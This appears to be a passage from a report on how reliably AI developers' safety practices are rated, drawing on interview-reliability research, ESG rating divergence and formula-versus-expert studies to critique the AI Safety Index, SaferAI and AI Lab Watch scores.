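Like members of a panel, two assessors who read the same file on an AI developer rely on the same evidence. If a hurried employee filled in the safety survey badly, both will read the same poor answers. To learn whether the assessment would give the same result again, they would have to request documents separately and speak to different staff. This takes more time, and the company may resent answering everything twice, but it would be worth trying with at least one developer.

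### Averaging several assessors

Adding assessors improves reliability because their separate errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the improvement. If r is the reliability of one assessor and k is the number of assessors, the reliability of their average is:

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

For three interviewers who each have a reliability of 0.44, the formula gives (3 × 0.44) / (1 + 2 × 0.44) = 1.32 / 1.88 = 0.70.

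| Interviewers | Unstructured (0.37 for one) | Average separate interview (0.44 for one) | Highly structured (0.59 for one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The first few additional interviewers raise reliability most. If a single interviewer's reliability is 0.44, a second adds 0.17 and a seventh adds 0.02. Two interviewers with a highly structured form do about as well as four average ones, so someone with a small budget should improve the form before hiring a third assessor.

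Suppose one assessor's ratings of different developers have a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale. With a reliability of 0.44, the error in a single rating has a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. Averaging four assessors' ratings reduces this to 0.37, and averaging seven reduces it to 0.28. Even with seven assessors, a difference of a tenth of a point between two developers would mean very little.

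Instead of averaging, one could find the best assessor and rely on her. Judge and colleagues describe a 1996 study of 62 interviewers who each held about 25 structured interviews. Validity, calculated separately for each interviewer, ranged from −0.10 to 0.65. Judge and colleagues conclude that interviewers differ vastly in ability and that employers should select them carefully.

But chance could explain that range, because a correlation calculated from 25 cases is very imprecise. If all 62 interviewers had been equally good, with a true validity of about 0.28, the worst and best results would typically have been around −0.2 and 0.7. Nobody has 25 AI developers with known outcomes to test an assessor on, so it isn't yet possible to pick the best assessor by track record.

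### How many conversations equal one structured interview

In *A counterintuitive hypothesis about employment interview validity and some supporting evidence*, Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004) asked whether structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones only because they are more reliable. They estimated that the average of three or four independent unstructured interviews predicts performance as well as one structured interview by a single interviewer.

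A rough calculation with the observed validities from the 1994 comparison, 0.24 for structured interviews and 0.18 for unstructured ones, gives the same answer. Averaging k interviews multiplies validity by the square root of k / [1 + (k − 1)r], where r is the correlation between ratings from different interviews. If r is 0.37, three unstructured interviews raise validity from 0.18 to 0.236 and four raise it to 0.248, so it takes between three and four to match one structured interview. No number of unstructured interviews would raise validity above 0.30, because averaging removes the interviewers' separate errors but doesn't make the interviewers look for anything new.

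Schmidt and Zimmerman's evidence for their explanation was mixed. They removed the estimated effect of unreliable interview ratings in four data sets. If reliability alone explained the difference between structured and unstructured interviews, the two types should then have predicted equally well. They did in one data set, but structured interviews still predicted better in another, and unstructured interviews predicted better in the remaining two.

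Three or four is therefore only a rule of thumb for employers. It still suggests that a board with several experienced advisers and no time to design a form could reasonably ask each of them for a holistic judgment and average the results. Each adviser would have to interview the head of safety separately and record a score before discussing it with the others, because a shared meeting or discussion would make the scores less independent.

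### When averaging fails

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the assessors' errors are independent. If they all make the same mistake, the average contains it too, however many assessors there are.

The interview figures show how large the effect can be. Applying the formula to the panel figure of 0.74 gives four panel members a reliability of 0.92, which looks excellent. But that figure only predicts how well they would agree with four more people watching the same interview. On the earlier breakdown of the variation, the share of the four-person average that reflects lasting differences between applicants is:

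0.44 / (0.44 + 0.30 + 0.26/4) = 0.55

Adding panel members reduces the 0.26 of variance that comes from differences in scoring, but not the 0.30 that comes from what the applicant happened to say that day. Seven members would reach a reliability of 0.57, and an unlimited number would reach 0.59. Two interviewers who meet the applicant separately reach 0.61, so on these assumptions a second interview improves reliability more than adding any number of people to the first.

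Even separate interviews don't reveal a bias that all the interviewers share. Judge and colleagues cite studies in which white interviewers tended to rate white applicants higher and black interviewers black applicants. Structured interviews did not remove the effect. Four white interviewers could therefore agree closely and all err in the same direction. A mixed group would disagree more but might produce a fairer average.

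Assessors of AI developers may make the same errors because they all rely on one leaked document or give too much credit to a company whose safety researchers they know. They may also have learned what a good safety framework looks like from the same few papers. Adding an assessor from aviation or banking would probably lower agreement within such a group, but her errors would be less likely to match theirs.

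The AI Safety Index is especially vulnerable to shared errors because its reviewers work from the same grading sheets. If the staff who compile the sheets overlook a failed safety test, all seven reviewers could miss it. Adding an eighth reviewer wouldn't help much. The Future of Life Institute could instead have a second team collect the evidence on one or two companies from scratch and ask some reviewers to grade from that team's evidence.

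Discussion can correct plain mistakes, such as an overlooked paragraph, but it also makes the assessors' scores dependent on one another, so they are no longer separate evidence. An easy solution is to record everyone's scores before the discussion, calculate agreement from those, and use the revised scores for the result.

### No reliability figures for the main ratings

An outsider can't apply the Spearman–Brown formula to the main ratings of AI developers, because they are published without a starting value for r. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential and gives no reliability figure in its methodology. It acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping grades consistent.

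SaferAI's method doesn't produce a figure for agreement either, because its team settled disagreements before publishing the scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that reasonable evaluators might disagree, particularly about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. The published quotations let readers challenge individual scores but don't show how often a second scorer would have chosen differently.

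Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch on his own, so there is no second set of scores to compare with his. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he doesn't "feel great about the numbers" and sees the site mainly as a collection of information. One reader asked him what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Two scorers would need to answer that question before they could be expected to agree.

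Index reviewers grade only some of the domains, so a domain grade may come from fewer than seven people. If reviewers were as reliable as separate job interviewers, seven of them would have a combined reliability of 0.85, but three would have only 0.70. Both figures are guesses, because a reviewer with a grading sheet may be more or less consistent than a job interviewer.

One reviewer can also change a company's overall grade. Suppose three people graded a domain in the July 2026 edition and one of them raised OpenAI from a C+ to a B-, a difference of 0.4 points. OpenAI's domain score would rise by 0.13 and its overall score by 0.022, from 2.28 to just above the 2.3 it needed for a C+.

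The Future of Life Institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers. With only nine companies, a single reliability figure would be imprecise. If two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.70, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.93. The spread would still show where the panel was divided.

SaferAI is better placed to measure reliability because it has 65 scores for each company. Two people could independently score the same two frameworks, giving 130 pairs of scores to compare. At ten minutes a score, this would take each person about 22 hours. The comparison would also show SaferAI which criteria caused disagreements and should be rewritten.

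### Comparing one rating with another

Without figures for individual assessors, the next best check is whether different organisations rank the same companies similarly. SaferAI's paper and the recent editions of the AI Safety Index cover five of the same companies.

| Company | SaferAI's paper, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
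| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for identical to −1 for exactly reversed. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies, it is:

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

SaferAI's scores and the July 2026 Index give the same ranking, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap third and fourth place. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

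This correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the scores are seven months apart and companies changed their practices and frameworks in between. The correlation with the December 2025 edition, from the same month as SaferAI's paper, is only 0.7, because the Future of Life Institute then ranked Meta below xAI. The institute's July 2025 edition ranked the five companies in the same order, so it also gives 0.7.

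With only five companies, rankings can also agree closely by chance. If one of the two rankings were random, they would correlate at 0.9 or higher in 5 of the 120 possible orders (about 4%) and at 0.7 or higher in 14 (about 12%). Most of the agreement is also on easy cases, since every column in the table ranks Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

The Index's ratings and SaferAI's are not independent, because the Index borrows SaferAI's indicators and evidence for safety frameworks. The Index also uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research as evidence on existential safety. If SaferAI misread a passage in a framework, the mistake could affect both sets of scores and make them look more consistent.

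Scores on the same criteria can also shift over time. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a July 2025 score sheet built on SaferAI's criteria, gave Meta 36%, OpenAI 34%, Google DeepMind and xAI 31%, and Anthropic 26%. In SaferAI's December paper, all five scored 5 to 10 percentage points lower on this dimension, in a similar order. On risk identification, Meta's score fell from 33% in the Future of Life Institute's sheet to 23% in the December paper, while xAI's rose from 5% to 22%.

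Some of these changes must be real. For example, xAI released the final version of its framework in August 2025. But the totals don't distinguish a change in a framework from a change in how strictly someone scores it. Re-scoring an unchanged framework after a few months, without looking at the old scores, would show how much the strictness had changed.

AI Lab Watch disagrees much more sharply with SaferAI about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scored the two companies almost equally, but according to its paper, AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. SaferAI also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but the match is a coincidence because the two scales measure different things.

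Assessors can also rank companies differently in similar categories. For planning, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. This category covers how companies prepare in case dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety proves difficult. A year later, the Index's panel graded a related domain, existential safety, and placed OpenAI slightly above Google DeepMind. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether the raters looked at different things or judged the same things differently.

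### Why ratings of companies diverge

Researchers have studied agreement between assessors in ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance performance for investors. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability of default, and companies report their finances under mature standards. Neither ESG performance nor AI safety practice has these advantages.

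Berg and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement between agencies. Scope divergence occurs when one agency considers lobbying, for example, and another doesn't. Measurement divergence occurs when agencies measure the same thing differently, such as when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from workers. Weight divergence occurs when agencies disagree about how much labour practices should count compared with lobbying.

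Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and product safety, and estimated the weight that each agency seemed to give each category. Simple weighted sums reproduced the original ratings well, explaining between 79% and 99% of the variation in each agency's ratings. With the ratings in this common form, they could calculate how much of the difference between agencies came from each source.

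| Source of disagreement | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% |
| Scope | 38% |
| Weights | 6% |

Agreeing on weights would have brought the ratings only slightly closer together, even though the agencies' priorities differed a great deal. For instance, none of KLD's three most important categories was among Moody's top three.

The boundary between scope and measurement depends on how broadly one defines a category. Berg and colleagues got consistent results with different categories and with data from another year. But they note that if they had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had nothing in common and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. The split between 56% and 38% is therefore less firm than the finding that weights matter little.

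Agencies measured even simple facts differently. Whether one person serves as both chair and chief executive should be easy to establish, yet agencies' scores on it correlated at only 0.59 on average. On lobbying, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated. Agencies generally agreed more on broad dimensions than on narrow categories, probably in part because errors cancelled out when they added the categories together. Two assessors can therefore give a developer similar totals while disagreeing on most of the categories behind them.

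Part of the measurement problem was a halo effect, in which a company that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with that agency in others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. Berg and colleagues suspect it has to do with how agencies organise their work. An assessor of AI developers could try scoring every company on one question before moving to the next, so that her overall opinion of a company is less likely to affect each answer.

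SaferAI attributes its disagreement with the other two ratings over Meta and Google DeepMind mainly to scope. It read only the frameworks, while the Index and AI Lab Watch also considered things such as safety research and model cards. The Index's grades partly support this explanation, because the gap between the two companies was much smaller on safety frameworks alone, though it didn't disappear. In July 2026, Google DeepMind led Meta by 0.69 points overall, but only by a C to a C- on safety frameworks.

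Differences in measurement probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", and gave Meta credit for describing in detail how its models could cause a catastrophe. A reviewer who cared less about firm wording could read the same two documents and prefer Google DeepMind's.

The choice of weights can still change the order of two developers with close scores. Meta scored 1, 6 and 3 percentage points higher than Google DeepMind on risk identification, risk analysis and governance, but 7 points lower on risk treatment. SaferAI weights the four dimensions equally, which puts Meta slightly ahead. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be ahead. No choice of weights could put xAI ahead of Anthropic, because Anthropic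 scored at least as high on every dimension.

Averaging different organisations' ratings differs from averaging the scores of several assessors who use one form, because the organisations may measure different things. If SaferAI scores written commitments and AI Lab Watch scores a wider range of actions, averaging their ratings combines the two in a way neither organisation intended, and the gap between the ratings may be more informative. An investor or a board would want to know if a company scores well for its framework but badly for its conduct.

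Requiring every organisation to use the same form would produce more agreement, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings. They argue that a standard would make an imperfect measure permanent, leave it open to manipulation by companies and discourage researchers from improving it. They also find that ESG ratings contain useful information even though raters disagree. Organisations that rate AI developers could keep their own forms and still score a few identical questions, such as whether a named person can halt a release. Differences in scope and weights would not affect those scores, so any remaining disagreement would have to come from the evidence the organisations found or how they scored it.

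## Combining ratings by formula or by overall judgment

After rating a developer on each question, an assessor still has to combine the ratings into a verdict. An expert can be good at collecting evidence but bad at combining it. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study of 193 patients, all of whom died of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Expert doctors rated several features of each patient's tissue sample and then judged how severe the disease was overall. The overall judgments had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' separate ratings did predict survival.

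Unlike most interview research, studies that compare formulas with overall judgment test one part of structure on its own, because they keep the evidence the same and change only how it is combined.

### Formulas compared with experts

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison between formulas and overall judgment back to 1928, when a sociologist named Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable in the records of each of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but they were much worse at predicting who would fail and left many cases undecided.

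By 1954, when Meehl reviewed the field in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, there were about 20 such studies. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. (Meehl originally counted one study as a win for the experts, but a later correction made it a tie.)

A formula can work with subjective ratings. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, psychiatrists rated patients on 30 points, some as impressionistic as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The researcher chose the weights by judgment. The resulting scale correctly predicted which of five outcomes a patient would have for about 81% of 343 patients, while the psychiatrists' own forecasts were right for about 45%.

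Grove and four colleagues later pooled 136 studies and published the full analysis in 2000. The studies covered predictions of medical diagnoses, parole violations, bankruptcies, success at work and much else. Each study compared the formula and the experts on the same cases, and the formula never used information that the experts lacked. Grove and Meehl counted one method as clearly more accurate only if the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct predictions. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in 8, while the two were roughly equal in the other 64.

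The eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference. In almost half the studies, experts and formulas did about equally well, so a formula is often no better than an expert but seldom worse. A formula is also cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a decision reached in a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as one made by a supervised clerk applying a formula.

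*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) made the same comparison for jobs and university places, using 25 samples from 17 studies. The figures below are correlations with the outcome, not corrected for range restriction or unreliable outcome measures.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate | Overall judgment |
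|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Weights fitted to one group of people usually work less well for the next group. When the strictest estimate allows for this, the formula's lead disappears for advancement and the other academic outcomes but remains for job performance.

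In five of the nine job performance samples, the researchers gave every rating equal weight instead of fitting weights to the data. The formula's correlations were higher in all five, ranging from 0.28 to 0.38 and averaging 0.33, while those of the overall judgments ranged from 0.16 to 0.30 and averaged 0.23. These samples are small, and in two of them the judgments covered fewer people than the formula did. They are still the most relevant samples for assessing AI developers, because nobody has the data to fit weights for that purpose. The average gap of 0.10 is also larger than the gap of 0.06 between the observed correlations of structured and unstructured interviews in the 1994 comparison.

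### Why experts lose information

People tend to give the same fact different weights in different cases. An assessor might treat a late test report as decisive evidence against a company she distrusts but dismiss it as slow paperwork at one she likes.

Researchers can measure how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy by making a statistical copy of an expert. They work out the average weight that the expert gave each fact across many past judgments, then apply those same weights to every case. Dawes reports that the copies predicted better than the experts in five sets of data. They should have predicted worse if the experts had good reasons for departing from their usual weights. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

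| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
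| Professors' later ratings of students, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that a formula gave to ellipses, by people in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

For the formulas in the random-weights column, Dawes and a colleague drew the weights by chance, ensuring only that each fact counted in the right direction. These formulas did about as well as the copies of the judges. The judges' weights therefore reflected little special knowledge, and the copies beat the judges mainly by being consistent.

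Job interviews show a similar pattern. Conway and colleagues found that making several ratings of each applicant was useful when a formula combined them, but found no evidence that it was useful when interviewers combined the ratings subjectively. Their study measured agreement between interviewers, not how well the ratings predicted performance.

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index also combine the evidence within each domain subjectively. They could instead score each indicator and let the organisers average the scores, but this would take the panel a good deal more time, because a reviewer who covered every domain would have to give 333 scores instead of 54 letter grades.

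### Why equal weights are usually good enough

Suppose two assessors each rate developers on testing (X) and governance (Y), and the two ratings are uncorrelated and equally spread out. One assessor thinks governance matters twice as much and uses X + 2Y. The other thinks the reverse and uses 2X + Y. Their totals still correlate at 0.80:

r = (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (1² + 2²) = 4/5

If scores for testing and governance correlate at 0.5, because careful companies tend to be careful about both, the differently weighted totals correlate at 0.93. This helps explain why differences in weights accounted for only 6% of the disagreement between ESG agencies.

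Fitted weights can do better than equal ones, but only with enough data. Dawes puts the requirement as high as 15 or 20 cases for each rating. At that ratio, fitting weights for four ratings would require 60 to 80 AI developers with known outcomes, and METR's list has twelve companies.

The bankruptcy study that Dawes describes is closer to judging developers than the studies of students are. In 1976, 43 loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and picked the 30 they expected to go bankrupt within three years. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better.

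Equal weighting can also help when nobody can measure the outcome. In the 1970s the police in Denver wanted a new type of bullet, which the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups opposed. Both sides argued over particular bullets without first agreeing on what a bullet should achieve. Two researchers asked policymakers to name the criteria and ballistics experts to rate each bullet on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the standard one and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it. A board could likewise decide what matters and have specialists rate the developer on each point.

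Even with equal weights, the result depends on good questions. Dawes requires that a higher rating always indicate a better outcome, and that the ratings have a similar spread before they are added. If every developer scores 1 or 2 on one question but anywhere from 1 to 5 on another, the second question will largely decide the ranking.

### The case for an overall judgment

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument against relying on a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Its designers left out broken legs because they are rare, but many other rare events could also make a formula wrong. If 50 such events each had an independent 1% chance of affecting a given assessment, about 39% of assessments would involve at least one. For an AI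 developer, the event might be the loss of its whole safety team last week, or a court filing showing that it falsified a test.

Grove and Meehl accept the example but doubt that experts recognise real broken legs. An expert and a formula are equally accurate when they agree, so if experts were right in most of the cases where they overruled the formula, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they are not. Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in this argument, because many disagreements come from inconsistent weighting and could hide good decisions to overrule the formula. They knew of no study that had separated deliberate disagreements from careless ones.

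They advise setting a high threshold for overruling a formula. The broken leg meets it because both the fact and its effect are almost certain. If the question is whether anyone at an AI developer can stop the next release, a signed record that the only person with that power has left and has not been replaced would also meet the threshold, but a rumour that the safety staff are unhappy would not.

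Adding up separate ratings also ignores how safeguards depend on one another. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI has no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, and that reviewers therefore considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding". A plain sum would still give xAI full credit for the thresholds.

The research suggests that ignoring such interactions usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Leaving aside one unusually large study, Grove and Meehl found that formulas with interactions were correct only about two percentage points more often than formulas without them. In the experiment with ellipses, the true values came from a formula made up entirely of products, yet a plain sum correlated with them at 0.97.

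But a formula's scores can correlate highly with the truth and still be badly wrong in a few cases. Suppose an assessor rates developers from 0 to 4 on testing and on the power to halt a release, and the real protection is the product of the two ratings. Across all 25 combinations, the sum correlates with the product at 0.89. Yet a developer with 4 for testing and 0 for the power to halt gets the same sum as one with 2 for both, although their products are 0 and 4. An employer can tolerate an occasional mistake like this. A safety assessor may care about that first developer more than any other, so the success of simple formulas in hiring is weaker evidence for using them in safety assessments.

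A third objection is that nobody can justify a formula's weights from data. SaferAI, for example, cannot show that covering known risks deserves ten times the weight of red-teamers' expertise. This is true, but a holistic assessor also uses weights, which are hidden and may shift from one company to the next. The objection is stronger if developers trade one safeguard for another. If ratings for testing and governance correlated at −0.5, the totals of the two assessors above would correlate at only 0.50, and the choice of weights could easily change the ranking.

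### Rating the parts first and judging last

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, propose a compromise called the mediating assessments protocol. They designed it for large business decisions, such as whether to buy another company. Principus' *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, a summary of their article, lists three core elements:

1. The decision-makers define in advance which separate assessments they need.
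2. They base each assessment on facts and make it independently of the others.
3. They make the final evaluation only when all the assessments are complete.

The final evaluation can be an overall judgment. Kahneman said in an interview published in the NZ Herald that an essential purpose of the protocol is "basically to delay intuition". *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a later account that Kahneman and Sibony helped write, states that the protocol's main aim is to reduce noise, or random variation in judgments.

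When assessing an AI developer, one person might rate the testing while another rates the power to halt a release, without seeing each other's results. They would then look at all the ratings together and discuss a verdict. A good conversation with the head of safety could still influence the verdict, but would be less likely to influence every rating.

The evidence for the protocol is mostly indirect. Kahneman and colleagues draw on hiring research, which supports fixed questions and separate ratings better than it supports a final overall judgment. The doctors in the Hodgkin's study also rated the parts first, but their overall judgments did not predict survival. Kuncel and colleagues compared two earlier analyses of assessment centres, where candidates do several exercises and assessors rate them on different qualities. A formula applied to the separate ratings correlated with performance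 at 0.45, and the assessors' overall ratings at 0.37, though the two may not have been based on exactly the same information.

The protocol is probably better than forming an impression first and then looking for reasons, but nothing in these results suggests that it would beat a formula applied to the same ratings. Kuncel and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody knew how well mixtures of formula and judgment worked, although close to half of the practitioners in a 1987 survey used such a mixture.

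They suggest several ways to combine the formula with overall judgment that would at least produce evidence. Experts could start from the formula's score and make limited adjustments, with a written reason for each. Experts could also report the score and their own verdict side by side. In that case, they should write down their verdict before anyone calculates the score, because the score may otherwise influence it.

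Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, gives a similar warning about Dawes's formula for predicting a couple's happiness, which subtracts how often they argue from how often they have sex. The formula worked well in several small studies, but researchers should ask about happiness before asking for the two counts, because one woman decided to file for divorce after adding them up.

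### Regrading the AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index averages its domain scores, so a good grade in one domain can make up for a bad one in another. Under a minimum rule, the weakest domain limits the overall grade. The table applies two such rules to the published domain grades. The strict rule caps the overall grade at the weakest domain's grade, and the looser one caps it one full letter higher.

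| Company | Published result | Strict cap | Looser cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | D | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | F | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

Under the strict cap, Anthropic drops from a C+ to a D+ and ties with OpenAI, and six companies fail instead of three. All nine companies have their lowest grade, or are tied for their lowest, in existential safety. Each company's overall grade under the strict cap is therefore its existential safety grade, and the 33 indicators in the other domains have no effect on it.

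Someone who thinks a company can't be called safe without a credible plan for controlling very advanced AI may consider a D+ more accurate. But a firm choosing a supplier for today's models would lose most of the information it needs. The looser cap changes only Meta's grade.

A minimum rule is also more sensitive to chance errors. Suppose a company deserves the same score in all six domains, and each domain score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The errors largely cancel in the average, which has a standard deviation of 0.16. The lowest of the six scores has a standard deviation of 0.26 and is on average about 0.5 points too low, because the rule selects the domain with the most negative error.

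Changing the weights would make much less difference at the top. Anthropic leads OpenAI in every domain except risk assessment, where both have a C+, so their scores differ by less than 0.4 points. If the other five domains kept equal weights, OpenAI could come first only if risk assessment had more than half of the total weight.

Rounding matters too, because the Future of Life Institute rounds its letter grades down. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, 0.04 points short of a B-, and xAI's 0.65 is an F, 0.05 points short of a D-. Rounding to the nearest grade would raise six of the nine companies by one step. The domain grades seem to be rounded down as well, since converting Anthropic's six letters back to numbers gives an average of 2.55, below its overall 2.66. An F in a domain could therefore mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7. Anyone using a cap should apply it to the unrounded domain scores,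 which the institute doesn't publish.

### Writing a fatal gap into the formula

A strong score should offset a weak one only if the strong safeguard can do what the weak one is meant to do. For example, if two independent misuse filters can each block a dangerous request, a strong one can make up for a weak one. If one catches 90% of such requests and the other 10%, together they catch 91%. Two filters that each catch 50% would together catch 75%.

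Other safeguards fail if any one step fails. To stop a dangerous release, tests have to reveal the danger, the result has to reach someone with authority, and that person has to act. Suppose the chances of success at these three steps are 90%, 90% and 10% at one developer, and 60% each at another.

| | Average of the three steps | Chance of stopping the release |
|---|---|---|
| First developer | 63% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8% |
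| Second developer | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 22% |

The first developer has a slightly higher average rating, although the second is more than twice as likely to stop a dangerous release. Even excellent testing can't stop a dangerous release if a manager ignores the results.

An assessor can build this into a formula by capping the score when an essential link is weak. The developer in the earlier invented example scored 4 for its thresholds, 2 for testing before release, 3 for the power to halt a release and 1 for outside checks, which averages 2.5. The assessor might adopt this rule:

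> The overall score is the average, capped at 2 if testing before release or the power to halt a release gets 2 or less.

The developer now scores 2. Its score of 1 for outside checks lowers the average but doesn't trigger the cap, because a company can stop a dangerous release without them. One of the holistic readers in that example noticed that late testing undermined everything else. A rule like this applies her insight to every developer, whether or not she likes its staff.

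A geometric mean is a gentler alternative. The assessor multiplies the four ratings and takes the fourth root, which here gives 2.2. Low ratings reduce this figure more than they reduce an ordinary average, but without a sudden drop. However, the result depends on the scale's lowest number. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the missing outside checks would count as 0 and the whole score would be 0.

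Assessors should use few caps and choose them before reading the files. If each cap has a 5% chance of being wrongly triggered for a sound developer, and the mistakes are independent, two caps would wrongly penalise that developer about 10% of the time and ten caps about 40% of the time. A single mistaken rating can also greatly lower a developer's overall rating if it triggers a cap, so if there is only enough money for a second assessor to check a few ratings, she should check the ones that can trigger a cap.

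## Whether findings about job applicants hold for companies

Some findings from hiring research probably still apply to safety assessments of AI developers, but others are useless there because developers differ from job applicants.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The 1994 comparison based its figure for structured interviews and job performance on 12,847 people, while METR's list of developers with a safety framework has twelve companies. If someone scored all twelve and the scores correlated at 0.40 with a later outcome, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.23 to 0.79, so the assessment could have no predictive value or could predict better than any hiring method. A researcher would need about 42 companies to have an 80% chance of showing that an assessment with a validity of 0.42 predicts better than chance. To have the same chance of showing that 0.42 is better than 0.19,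 the validities Sackett and colleagues found for structured and unstructured interviews, the researcher would need about 240 companies for each method if the two methods covered different companies.

Developers also have no equivalent of a supervisor's rating. The most important outcome is whether a company's models cause a catastrophe, and catastrophes are rare. If each of twelve developers had an independent 1% chance of causing one each year, there would be a 55% chance of none in five years. Every developer would then have the same outcome, so nobody could calculate a correlation. If exactly one developer did cause a catastrophe, a random ranking would have a one in twelve chance of placing it last.

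A public assessment may also change the outcome it predicts. If an assessor tells a developer that nobody can halt a release, and the developer fixes the problem, the warning was correct but will look like a false alarm in light of the developer's later record.

Job applicants speak for themselves in an interview, but a company chooses who speaks for it. An assessor may judge the head of safety accurately and still learn little about the engineers who run the tests. She can reduce this problem by choosing some of the interviewees herself.

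Companies can also change faster than people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, both changed since the company's previous report. A researcher who waits a year to measure the outcome may be studying practices the assessor never saw.

Developers are easier to study than applicants for two reasons. Rejected applicants drop out of the data, but developers that score poorly stay in business, so researchers can keep observing them. Twenty assessors can also judge the same documents without changing them, whereas an applicant's answers would start to sound rehearsed after repeated interviews.

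| Finding from earlier research | Does it apply to developers? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones | No | Both figures are correlations with job performance |
| Structured interviews predict better | Perhaps, but the size of the advantage is unknown | The advantage varies even between jobs and outcomes |
| Formulas usually do at least as well as experts | Probably | Studies covered medicine, parole and bankruptcy as well as jobs |
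| Averaging independent assessors reduces error | Yes | This is arithmetic, but someone has to measure how well single assessors agree |
| Interviewers feel well informed after a useless conversation | Probably | The weakness is the interviewer's, though the experiments used students |

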